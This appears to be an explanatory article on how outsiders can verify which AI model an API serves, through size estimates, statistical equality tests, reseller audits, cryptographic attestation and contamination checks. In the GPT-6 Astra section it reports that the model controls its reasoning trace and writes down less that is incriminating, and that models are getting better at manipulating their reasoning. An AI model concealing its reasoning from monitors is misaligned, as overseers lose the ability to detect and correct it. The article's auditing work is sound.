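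Both methods can badly underestimate a model that refuses to answer or whose developer kept facts out of its training. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text so that they would retain few facts. One with 3 billion parameters scored 3.8% on a set of factual questions, while a normally trained model of the same design scored 40.3%. A normally trained model with 135 million parameters scored 12.5%, so the 3-billion-parameter model, judged by its knowledge, would look more than 20 times smaller than it is.

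A hidden search tool would cause the opposite error. The lower bound holds only if the answers come from the model's weights, and a small model that looks up answers could be mistaken for a much larger one.

Even an exact parameter count would be a poor guide to how well a model reasons. Li cites evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on common tests. Size estimates are more useful for checking narrower claims, such as whether a "new" model is much larger than the last one.

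### Signs of routers and sub-model calls

Outsiders who suspect that several models are answering usually point to one of four signs. Each has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Suspicious explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Response times fall into two groups | A router is choosing between a fast model and a slow one | The servers are busy, or one model reasons for longer on some requests |
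| The bill covers more tokens than the user sent and received | The system is calling other models | The extra tokens are hidden reasoning or standing instructions |
| The text splits into tokens as it would in another company's model | That company's model is answering | The developer trained its own model from that company's open weights, or adopted its tokenizer |
| Similar questions get excellent and terrible answers | Different models are answering them | One model has uneven skills, or luck varies between attempts |

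Billed token counts are an especially weak sign of what runs behind the interface. Carlini and colleagues found that gpt-3.5-turbo added seven overhead tokens to every query, and today's reasoning models can add thousands.

Uneven quality can give no evidence of whether an interface runs one model or several. Suppose a router picks at random, sending 20% of requests to a strong model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time and 80% to a weak one that is right 40% of the time. The system's success rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%. A single model that is right half the time would produce the same pattern of successes and failures on that question, no matter how many separate requests were sent.

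Putting two equally hard questions in each request would help. If one model answers each correctly half the time, independently, it gets both right 25% of the time. The router gets both right in 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.4² = 29% of requests, because when a request reaches the strong model, that model answers both questions. The gap would reach two standard errors after roughly 500 requests. Even then, the tester would know only that something varies between requests, which could be how long a single model spends reasoning.

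A faulty router is hard to diagnose from a product's answers, even for people who know the router exists. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that it was worse than its predecessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the automatic switcher between models had been out of service for part of the day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber", and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. The users were right that the quality was poor, but they could not have told from the answers whether the cause was a weak model or a broken switcher. Outsiders have the same difficulty checking the claim that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro is really several models.

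The signs are more convincing when they occur together. For example, busy servers could explain why some answers are slower, but not why the slow answers also show a different way of splitting text into tokens. Statistical tests can also compare an API's outputs with those of a known model, but only if the outsider already suspects a particular model.

### Two cases of another company's model

Asking a chatbot what it is, a common first step, proves little because a model can't inspect its own weights. Its answer comes from its training or its system prompt, and training text from the web now includes a lot of writing by other chatbots. DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, often identified itself as ChatGPT, but its weights were open, so anyone could download it and confirm that it was a different model.

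In September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the writing-software company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the world's best open-weight model. He said it was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained to detect and correct its own mistakes. Outside testers couldn't reproduce its scores with the weights he had published. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a private endpoint, where the model did much better.

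Users soon reported that a public endpoint was passing their requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its answers sometimes named Anthropic as the developer, but this was weak evidence on its own, since DeepSeek-V3 has also identified itself as ChatGPT. Users also found that the endpoint removed the word "Claude" from its answers and cut off text at points that fitted Claude's tokenizer rather than Llama's. The tokenizer evidence was stronger because training a Llama model on Claude's outputs could have made it identify itself as Claude but would not have changed its tokenizer.

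Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data and hosted the model, denied ever serving another provider's model, but he acknowledged the reports about the tokenizer and the missing word and promised to look into them. Shumer apologised for making claims that the evidence did not yet support. In a later post-mortem, Chaudhary released material for reproducing the benchmark results and said that a bug in the testing code had inflated some of the original scores. The reports about the endpoint are fairly strong circumstantial evidence, but only its server logs could show what was running that week. The published weights were separate from the endpoint, and anyone could test them.

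The evidence was more direct for Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor released in March 2026. Cursor announced it as its own model and didn't mention a base model. Within a day or so, a developer examining the API traffic found a model identifier that began "kimi-k2p5-rl". The identifier suggested that Composer 2 was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with further reinforcement learning.

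Cursor confirmed that it had built the model on Kimi. Lee Robinson, who works on developer education there, said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing that went into the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said that not naming Kimi at the start was a mistake. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that the use was authorised through a commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI.

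A company could change an identifier or leave an old one in place by accident, so only Cursor's confirmation settled the matter. Li's work suggests another way to investigate such cases, by comparing two models' wrong answers to obscure questions. Many models answer correctly that Paris is the capital of France, but two that give the same false opening date for a museum may well share an ancestor. Li found that this test could distinguish models that share weights from ones that a company had retrained from scratch.

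Knowing about the base changes who deserves credit for Composer 2. It doesn't make the product any worse at writing code.

### The suspected chess engine

In September 2023, people discovered that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model for completing text, could play decent chess. Mathieu Acher, a French computer scientist, had it play against chess engines and estimated its rating at about 1,750, the level of a good club player. OpenAI's chat models were much worse. A year later, the blogger Dynomight tested a range of newer models and found that nearly all played terribly, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct still played well. Some readers suspected that OpenAI had connected the older model to a chess engine.

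Later tests made that unlikely. In Acher's experiments, the model made an illegal move in 16% of games, which an ordinary chess engine would never do. A network can also evidently learn to play from written moves alone. Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, trained a tiny language model with 50 million parameters only on the text of chess games, and it reached a rating of about 1,300.

Dynomight then found that GPT-4o, a newer chat model, played far better after seeing a few examples or when told to repeat the whole game before choosing a move. The chat format had partly concealed an ability the model already had. OpenAI researchers had also disclosed, in a paper on a different subject, that GPT-4's training data included chess games, but only from players rated 1,800 or higher. If the same was true of GPT-3.5, it would have had good games to learn from.

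None of this rules out an engine, since OpenAI could have connected a weak one that sometimes makes illegal moves. But it would have had to add the engine to a minor model and leave it out of its flagship products. Training data and prompt format explain the same results without a secret component.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's architecture

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), the report relied on an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development", who called the technique recurrent depth. Researchers also call a model that uses this technique a looped transformer.

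Unlike an ordinary transformer, a looped transformer sends each token through some of its layers more than once before producing any text. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher who writes about model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model that uses its 22 layers twice. Each token goes through 44 layers' worth of computation, but the provider has to store the weights of only 22.

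The report alarmed safety researchers because developers look for misbehaviour by reading models' reasoning traces. If a model can do more work between tokens, it may need to write down less of its reasoning.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that "confused reporting" risked setting off a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim points out that the reply didn't rule out recurrence, and that OpenAI gave no further detail when asked. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping. This would confirm some use of recurrence, but it is Kahn's paraphrase, and Pachocki doesn't say it in the statements Kahn quotes.

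OpenAI did confirm that Astra is harder to monitor. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its reasoning trace and less likely to write down anything incriminating. The card's section on data and training doesn't mention the architecture. In Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI disputes The Information's account and says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but not by design. Three days after the launch, Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) gave three reasons why monitoring was getting harder, none of which was recurrent depth. The reasons were that models' reasoning is increasingly mixed up with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, that models are getting better at manipulating their reasoning, and that better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down.

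Raschka thinks Astra highly likely uses some looping, because of the report, the promising research and Pachocki's remark about depth. But Raschka adds that the remark would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. If GPT-4 had 100 layers (OpenAI has never published the number), Astra could have 200 separate layers, 100 layers used twice or 50 used four times, and Pachocki's remark would be true in each case.

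Shorter reasoning traces don't distinguish between these possibilities either. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, needs about 80% more tokens to perform similarly, and nobody takes this as evidence that Sol has an unusual architecture. As Raschka wrote when the story broke, reused layers add hidden computation between tokens just as ordinary layers do.

In fact, no set of outputs could prove that a model is looped. Imagine a layer that doubles a number and adds one. Used twice, it turns *x* into

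2(2*x* + 1) + 1 = 4*x* + 3.

Two separate layers that each double their input and add one also give 4*x* + 3. So does one layer that multiplies by four followed by another that adds three. Someone who sees only that 1 becomes 7 and 2 becomes 11 can't tell which of these machines produced the results.

The same goes for a real transformer. If someone copied the weights of Nanbeige's 22 layers into a second set of 22 and stacked one set on the other, the resulting 44-layer model would compute the same probabilities for every prompt. Carlini and colleagues' attack would find the same width in both. Response times wouldn't help much in telling them apart because, as Raschka explains, the two versions do about the same amount of computation and need the same working memory for earlier tokens. The main difference is how much space the weights take up on the provider's servers, which customers can't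 see.

A model that reasons unusually well for the number of facts it knows might be looped. Raschka describes a 2025 study in which reusing layers improved a model's performance on multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much information it could store. However, using every layer twice saves at most half the parameters, and a factor of two is well within the threefold error of Li's method. A developer could also get the same combination by training a model on more mathematics and less trivia.

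*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. But even if the two designs behave identically, OpenAI's choice between them could matter later. Some looped models get better results when they run more passes than usual, while an ordinary model's depth is fixed once training ends. The article quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who worried that Astra might let OpenAI increase the number of passes, and that OpenAI had set this "dial" low for now.

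Published experiments suggest there would be limits to raising the number of passes through a model's layers. One research model, usually trained with 32 passes or fewer, made effective use of 64, but another group found that performance became unpredictable beyond the number used in training. The largest looped model the article discusses makes only two passes. Still, if OpenAI can adjust the number of passes in Astra, tests of the public version would measure it at a single setting, and OpenAI could have a stronger system without training a new model. To rule this out, outsiders would need to know how many distinct layers Astra has, how many times each token passes through them, and what happens when OpenAI raises that number.

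## Checking which model an API serves

An evaluation is useful to a customer only if the API still serves the model that the evaluators tested. A provider can change the model without changing its name or price. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), which proposes a way to prove what an API ran, lists several changes that would save a provider money, including switching to a smaller model at busy times, rounding the weights more heavily, lowering the reasoning budget, and returning a stored answer to someone else's similar question.

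How well an outsider can check for such changes depends on who runs the API.

| Seller | Example | What an auditor can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party host | A cloud company running Meta's open-weight Llama | The weights Meta published |
| Reseller | A website selling discounted access to GPT-5 | OpenAI's official API |
| First-party provider | OpenAI selling GPT-5 | The same API's earlier outputs |

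Evidence against one kind of seller doesn't count against the others. If a discount website sells a cheap model as GPT-5, OpenAI's own customers have no new reason to doubt that they are getting the model they pay for.

### Comparing two sets of answers

An auditor can't identify the model behind an API by comparing single answers, because models choose tokens partly at random. Turning the randomness off doesn't fully solve this. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that even when models always chose the most likely token, commercial hosts' answers to 100 prompts never exactly matched those from local copies of the same models. Differences in hardware and software probably explain this.

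The auditor therefore collects many answers from the API and many from a reference model, a trusted copy of the model the API is supposed to serve. A statistical test then estimates how likely a difference at least this large would be if both sets of answers came from the same distribution.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, built such a test. In their main experiments they took 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages and asked each model to continue them, with ten continuations per extract. To measure how similar two continuations of the same extract are, they counted the positions at which both have the same token. (For commercial APIs, which often return only text, they compared characters instead.) They then calculated

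distance = average similarity within the reference's answers + average similarity within the API's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

Statisticians call this the maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose a prompt asks for a colour, and the reference answers "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, while the API gives each answer half the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two API answers match with probability 0.5, and a reference answer and an API answer match with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The distance is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. It would be zero if the API had the same probabilities as the reference.

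Even when two sets of answers come from the same model, the distance between them is almost never exactly zero, so the auditor needs to know how large a distance chance alone could produce. One way is to mix the two sets, split them at random into two new sets, and recalculate the distance, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the API differs from the reference. This test will wrongly flag an API that serves the reference model about 5% of the time.

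The test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference in an API. Its median power was 77.4% against rounded weights and watermarked text. When Gao and colleagues compared characters, the test always detected a swap between unrelated models, but it detected Llama 3.1 8B with its weights rounded to 8 bits only 7% of the time, barely more often than it would have flagged an unmodified API.

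Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (each is one model at one provider) at nine companies that hosted Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint failed only if it differed from Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. No audit cost more than a dollar. Liang co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this in the paper and say they did not share the work with any provider before publication.

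A failed test doesn't prove fraud. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its answers were also less varied, possibly because it ignored the requested temperature, the setting that controls randomness. A failing endpoint isn't necessarily worse, either. On a coding benchmark, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracies differed.

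### Tests that need fewer or less obvious questions

Customers rarely ask the same question ten times, so a dishonest provider could notice an auditor doing it. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each question to the API only once and use questions that real people have asked chatbots.

For each question, the auditor also generates 100 answers with a local copy of the model. The auditor uses the local copy to score how surprising every answer is, based on how far down the model's list of likely next tokens each token comes, then ranks the API's answer among the 100. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over 100 questions, about ten of the API's answers should fall in the most surprising tenth. If 30 do, the API is probably running something else.

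The rank test usually beat Gao's at detecting weights rounded to 4 bits, but neither reliably detected 8-bit rounding. The rank test was also less sensitive to formatting. Gao's test flagged a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face in every trial, because the API left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the rate fell to 21%. But the rank test needs the model's weights, so nobody outside OpenAI can use it on GPT-5.

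*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that works on closed models sold through resellers. Like Li's comparison, it uses wrong answers to obscure questions as evidence. A false answer that one model gives every time works as a fingerprint, because unrelated models rarely give the same one.

The auditor asks the official API to propose obscure facts with numerical answers, then asks about each fact again with different wording and settings. The auditor keeps only the questions that get the same answer every time, whether or not that answer is true, and measures how often the official API's later answers differ from the stored ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this happened on 1.3% of 224 questions. Because that figure could be low by chance, the test assumes that the true rate could be as high as about 4.4%. A reseller's endpoint fails if it gives roughly 16 or more mismatches,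 which an endpoint serving the real model would do less than 5% of the time.

Fang and colleagues tried this on 16 commercial endpoints, pretending that each was sold as each of the others. They counted a substitution as economically relevant if the substitute was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price band. KBF detected all 155 economically relevant substitutions and raised no false alarms when they tested each endpoint against itself. Once the auditor has the questions, a test costs about $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra and less for the other models they tried.

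### When only some of the traffic is swapped

A dishonest seller can make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Suppose it does this to 15% of requests, chosen at random, and the auditor can recognise every swapped answer. The chance that *m* queries all get the real model is 0.85^*m*. This is 5.4% for 18 queries and 4.6% for 19, so the auditor needs 19 queries to have at least a 95% chance of catching a swap.

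Real detectors miss some swaps. If the auditor recognises a fraction *q* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.15*q*)^*m*.

They also produce false positives. The last column of this table gives the chance that an honest seller would return at least one answer that looks like a swap, assuming that 1% of genuine answers do.

| Swaps the auditor recognises | Queries for a 95% chance of catching one | Chance of accusing an honest seller |
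|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19 | 17% |
| 50% | 39 | 32% |
| 20% | 99 | 63% |
| 10% | 199 | 86% |

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, prove a general version of this result. 3/(ε*q*) queries are always enough for a 95% chance of detection, where ε is the share of traffic swapped. For the first row, this gives 20 queries instead of the exact 19. They also show how rarely genuine answers must look like a swap. Over 19 queries, the rate can be no more than about one in 380 if the risk of accusing an honest seller is to stay below 5%.

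If false signs are more common than that, a single suspicious answer is weak evidence, and the auditor has to count suspicious answers over many queries. Suppose 10% of genuine answers and 50% of swapped ones look suspicious. With 15% of traffic swapped, the overall rate rises only from 10% to 16%, and the auditor needs about 330 queries for a 95% chance of detecting the rise with a 5% risk of a false accusation. If the seller halves the swapped share, the auditor needs about 1,200 queries, nearly four times as many, whereas a detector that gave no false signs would need only twice as many.

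Zhang, Zhang and Qin's own detector, IRIS, tells models apart by their different biases when generating random digits. In a typical comparison of two commercial models, it needed about 32 queries to detect an API that substituted the other model on 10% of requests, and 16 when the share was 20%. It did much worse with closely related models, such as two from the same family.

For KBF, Fang and colleagues simulated partial swapping by replaying stored answers. Two rounds of questions were enough to detect the swap 95% of the time once a budget model answered 15% to 34% of requests, depending on which models they paired. The threshold rose to between 22% and 55% when the substitute was in the same class as the advertised model.

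All these calculations assume that each request has the same chance of a swap. A seller that uses the cheap model only during busy hours could pass a test run entirely at night, however many queries it included, so an auditor should spread the queries over different days and times.

### What audits of resellers have found

OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell to customers in some countries, including China, and many researchers find official prices high. Unofficial resellers have emerged in response. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls their services shadow APIs and identifies 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Fifteen of the 17 had no identifiable company behind them.

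The researchers tested eight models on each of three popular services. They used LLMmap, a tool that sends a model a fixed set of questions and compares its replies with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. On two services, the model advertised as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one service's GPT-4o mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, which is similarly small.

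In a controlled trial, LLMmap wrongly flagged only 3% of its tests on endpoints that served the advertised model. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about one of the 24 endpoints, but it flagged eleven. However, the trial included only three endpoints that served the advertised model, and some of the eleven mismatches are hard to explain as cheating. In four of them, LLMmap identified a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller would rarely gain by making that substitution on purpose. The reseller may have set up its software carelessly, or LLMmap may have confused closely related models.

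The worst drop in quality was at the three resellers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, though LLMmap identified all three as serving that model. They got about 37% of a set of medical exam questions right, while Google's own API got 83.8%. If LLMmap was right, something other than the model was lowering the scores, perhaps a different setting or a limit on reasoning. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say the scores alone can't establish the cause. Whatever the cause, a paper that reported the resellers' results as Gemini's would have badly underestimated the model.

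Fang and colleagues' audit of resellers found a lower rate. KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms, although two of the seven were close to the threshold. Six of the seven sold Claude models, and KBF flagged none of the six endpoints that sold GPT-5.4. Cheaper endpoints seem more likely to be flagged. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and KBF flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one.

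Neither figure estimates how common cheating is among resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues chose popular services and limit their conclusions to the three they tested. They also left out companies that publicly document where their models come from, such as Microsoft's Azure and the routing service OpenRouter. Both audits used an official or authorised API as the baseline for honest service, so neither could have detected a problem with that API.

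### Why a careful provider could still pass

Cai and colleagues looked for ways a dishonest provider could beat the tests. The easiest is to change the model only slightly. They trained text classifiers on 10,000 examples to distinguish four models' answers from those of the same models with weights rounded to 8 bits. The classifiers did no better than chance, although similar ones can tell different companies' models apart about 98% of the time.

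Rounding that nobody can detect may not matter much to most customers, but a change too subtle for one kind of test can still affect a customer's work. Llama 3 70B's score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 78.2% to 77.8% after rounding, while the smaller Llama 3 8B fell from about 20% to 15% on a set of mathematics problems.

Small changes to a model are even harder to detect when the provider uses the changed version for only some answers. When 20% of answers came from an 8-bit version, Gao's test flagged the provider no more often than it would have flagged an honest one.

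Tests can also wrongly flag honest providers because of natural variation. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared providers that all hosted the same open-weight model and could tell the providers apart in 14 of 15 pairs, apparently because of rounding and differences in low-level software, so a test that sensitive will flag almost every provider. Wrappers can also cause false alarms. Fang and colleagues ran honest endpoints with different system prompts, temperatures and added documents, as a business might, and Gao's test flagged 29 of 30. Gao's test depends on both sides of the comparison using the same settings, which an auditor of a closed product often can't arrange. KBF flagged none of the 30, though its designers also chose the conditions of the comparison.

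Finally, a provider that recognises test questions, such as benchmark questions or "What model are you?", can send them to the real model and everything else to a cheap one. Fresh, ordinary-looking questions are harder to recognise. But Zhu and colleagues didn't test their method against a provider that knew how it worked, and Fang and colleagues say that KBF offers no security against one that can recognise every question.

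### Auditing the company that made the model

With a first-party closed model, the central difficulty is that outsiders have no independent reference, only what the same API produced earlier.

On the day of an evaluation, the evaluator can save several hundred answers to private questions, along with the exact settings. Anyone who later relies on the evaluation can ask the questions again and use Gao's test or KBF to compare the two sets of answers. If they differ clearly, the old scores may no longer apply.

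A difference between saved and new answers wouldn't show what had changed. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, new answers to biology questions would have stopped matching saved ones even if the weights were identical. A match would be limited evidence too, because the answers would also match if the provider had served a weaker model than advertised from the start.

Some closed models are also available through an authorised cloud company. Fang and colleagues used Amazon's version of Claude Opus 4.6 as their reference. Comparing Amazon's version with Anthropic's own API might reveal a change at one of them, but this isn't an independent check on Anthropic because Anthropic supplies the model to both.

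### Attestation by secure hardware

To gain outsiders' trust, a provider can offer attestation, which is evidence tied to the computation itself. One form uses a trusted execution environment, a secure area of the processor that even the machine's owner can't secretly alter. When the server loads the software and weights, the chip calculates a hash, a short code that would change if even one weight did. It then signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. A customer can check the signature and compare the hash with one the provider has published, without seeing the weights.

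This protection slows the server modestly. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected server produced 3% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to start answering. They think the serving software would also have to be open source, because a hash means little if nobody knows what the software does.

Customers must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Song objects that the method relies on the manufacturer's keys and firmware for its security and doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips.

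### Attestation by cryptographic proof

Cryptographic proofs avoid that dependence on the manufacturer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then attach a proof to each answer showing that the committed weights produced that answer. Someone without the weights can check the proof, and a false one has a negligible chance of passing.

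Producing the proof takes a lot of computation, because the provider has to turn an enormous number of arithmetic steps into equations and prove them all. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition network. Systems published between September and November 2026 handle large language models.

| System | Model | Proving time | Main limitation |
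|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | By default, checks one token per proof |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Gradually leaks the weights |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | Llama-2-70B | 1,259 seconds for one run | Proved 5 of 163 parts |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds for one proof | By default, tolerates many wrong steps |

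The times aren't directly comparable, because the systems prove different things and ran on different machines.

Anthropic and several academic partners built FlashProve. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as a way to show that nobody has secretly substituted another model. The proof hides the weights, so it could work for a closed model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. The table's figures for FlashProve come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a competing system. Solberg points out that FlashProve doesn't check the random choice of tokens, and that the proof still passes if a provider cuts an answer short. Sable checks both, at 41 to 50 times the cost of producing the answer, or about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. But its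 proofs reveal a little about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model.

At these prices a provider is unlikely to prove every answer, but it could prove a sample. If proofs cost 50 times as much as answers, proving one answer in a thousand would add 5% to the computing bill. A cheaper model's answer would almost never have a valid proof, so checking proofs comes close to the perfect detector in the swapped-traffic example. A customer who demanded proofs for 19 random answers, at a cost of about $1.22 at Sable's price, would have a 95% chance of exposing a provider that swapped 15% of its answers. The customer would have to choose the answers after receiving them, so that the provider couldn't know in advance which ones it would have to prove.

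Another way to save money is to prove only part of each computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) splits a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 parts, makes the provider commit to the results of all of them, and then proves the first, the last and three others chosen at random. If one of the 161 parts in between is wrong, a single audit has a 1.9% chance of including it. An auditor would need 160 independent audits of the same fault for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

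FlashProve, Sable and Sampled Layerwise Proofs prove calculations with whole numbers, but providers normally run models with floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding varies between machines. A provider using these methods therefore has to serve a whole-number version of its model, which isn't quite the same as the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely next token only 86.3% of the time. For two similar models, though, the conversion lowered scores on standard knowledge and mathematics tests by less than two percentage points.

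FlashProve-Next instead checks random samples of the ordinary floating-point computation and allows for rounding errors. At its default setting, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Song chose this setting to catch wholesale cheating, such as sending the request to another model. Lowering the tolerated share of wrong computation to 10% would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

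### What an attestation proves

A complete proof establishes that the committed model produced a particular answer to a particular input, but not that the model is any good. Lim and Yong write that a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name". A company could commit to a mediocre model, call it the best in the world, and still prove that the model produced every answer.

The proof may also leave out the systems around the model. Song's design covers hidden system prompts and hidden reasoning, but not whether the results from outside tools are true. Separate models that filter requests or summarise reasoning would need their own commitments. If Fable 5's filter diverted a question to Opus 4.8, a proof could show that Opus 4.8 wrote the answer, but not why the filter diverted the question.

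An attestation is most useful when an evaluator records the commitment of the model it tests. Customers who later receive answers with the same commitment know that the evaluator's scores apply to the weights they are using. Without that record, they can prove that the model hasn't changed since the provider published its commitment, but not that it is the model the evaluator tested.

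## Telling reasoning from recall when training data are secret

An attestation can establish which model produced an answer, but not whether the model worked it out or had seen it in training. Usually only the developer can search the training data to find out.

Django, a popular framework for building websites, once had a bug that let usernames end in a line break. Django's programmers fixed it by changing `$` to `\Z` in the pattern that checks usernames. The bug is now one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks AI systems to fix real bugs in public software. A system could arrive at the fix in four ways, which have different implications for how well it would fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

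| How the system got the fix | What to expect on fresh bugs |
|---|---|
| It remembered this fix from training | The success is almost no evidence either way |
| It had seen the same mistake in another program | It should do well on bugs that resemble known ones, and worse on others |
| It found the published fix online | It should do well only if someone has posted an answer and it can search |
| It worked the fix out | It should do about as well on fresh bugs of similar difficulty |

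The repaired code is identical in all four cases. For this bug, recall is a real possibility. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the task's ID, wrote out the new pattern and the exact line numbers of the change.

A model that remembers an answer might still have been able to work it out. Suppose a model has memorised a share *m* of a benchmark, gets all of those questions right, and solves a share *r* of the others. Its score is

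*m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*.

A model can score 80% on a test by memorising none of it and solving 80% of the questions, or by memorising half and solving 60% of the rest. An outsider can only tell these cases apart by looking for signs of memorisation or by using questions the model can't have seen.

### Getting a model to recite the test

OpenAI looked for signs of memorization by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each SWE-bench Verified task, with 15 turns to draw out details. Each model reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

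OpenAI's engineers also reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. For example, some hidden tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. These flawed tasks happen to be good tests of memory, because a model that has seen the real fix doesn't have to guess the name. By September 2026 the top score on the benchmark was 97.0%, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code. That score means 15 failures, so the leading system must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks. It could have guessed some of the missing details from the surrounding code, but probably not all of them.

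A model that recites a test without being given the answer has almost certainly seen the test. It may also have seen tests that it doesn't recite, and a developer can train a model not to repeat such text.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a simpler check on four open-weight base models, which are not yet trained to chat. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with their answers. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, the 164 programming problems on which OpenAI had tested Codex-S, and copied a typing error. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9.1%.

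The researchers then marked every recited question wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the adjustment cut ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. But ERNIE had recited 80.1% of the questions, so the highest adjusted score it could have received was 19.9%. It got about 86% of the unrecited questions right, compared with about 92% of the recited ones. In the notation above, the adjusted score estimates (1 − *m*) × *r*, but a buyer wants to know *r*. The 86% could also be too high, since ERNIE may have memorised questions that it didn't recite.

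### Testing the order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that doesn't require the model to recite anything. It relies on many test sets being exchangeable, which means that no order of the questions is more natural than any other. A model that has never seen the file should therefore not tend to assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one, but if it trained on several copies, it may have learned that question 17 comes after question 16.

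In the simplest version, the tester joins the questions into one long text and gets the log probability that the model assigns to it, then does the same for *m* random shuffles. If *b* of the shuffles score higher than the published order, the *p*-value is

(*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1).

With 99 shuffles, none of which beats the published order, this is 0.01. A *p*-value of one in a million would take almost a million shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also developed a cheaper version. They cut the file into *r* blocks, shuffle the questions within each block, and calculate for block *i*

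*s*ᵢ = log probability of the published order − average log probability of the shuffled orders.

If the model hasn't seen the file, these differences should average zero. The test statistic is

*t* = (mean of *s*) / (standard deviation of *s* / √*r*).

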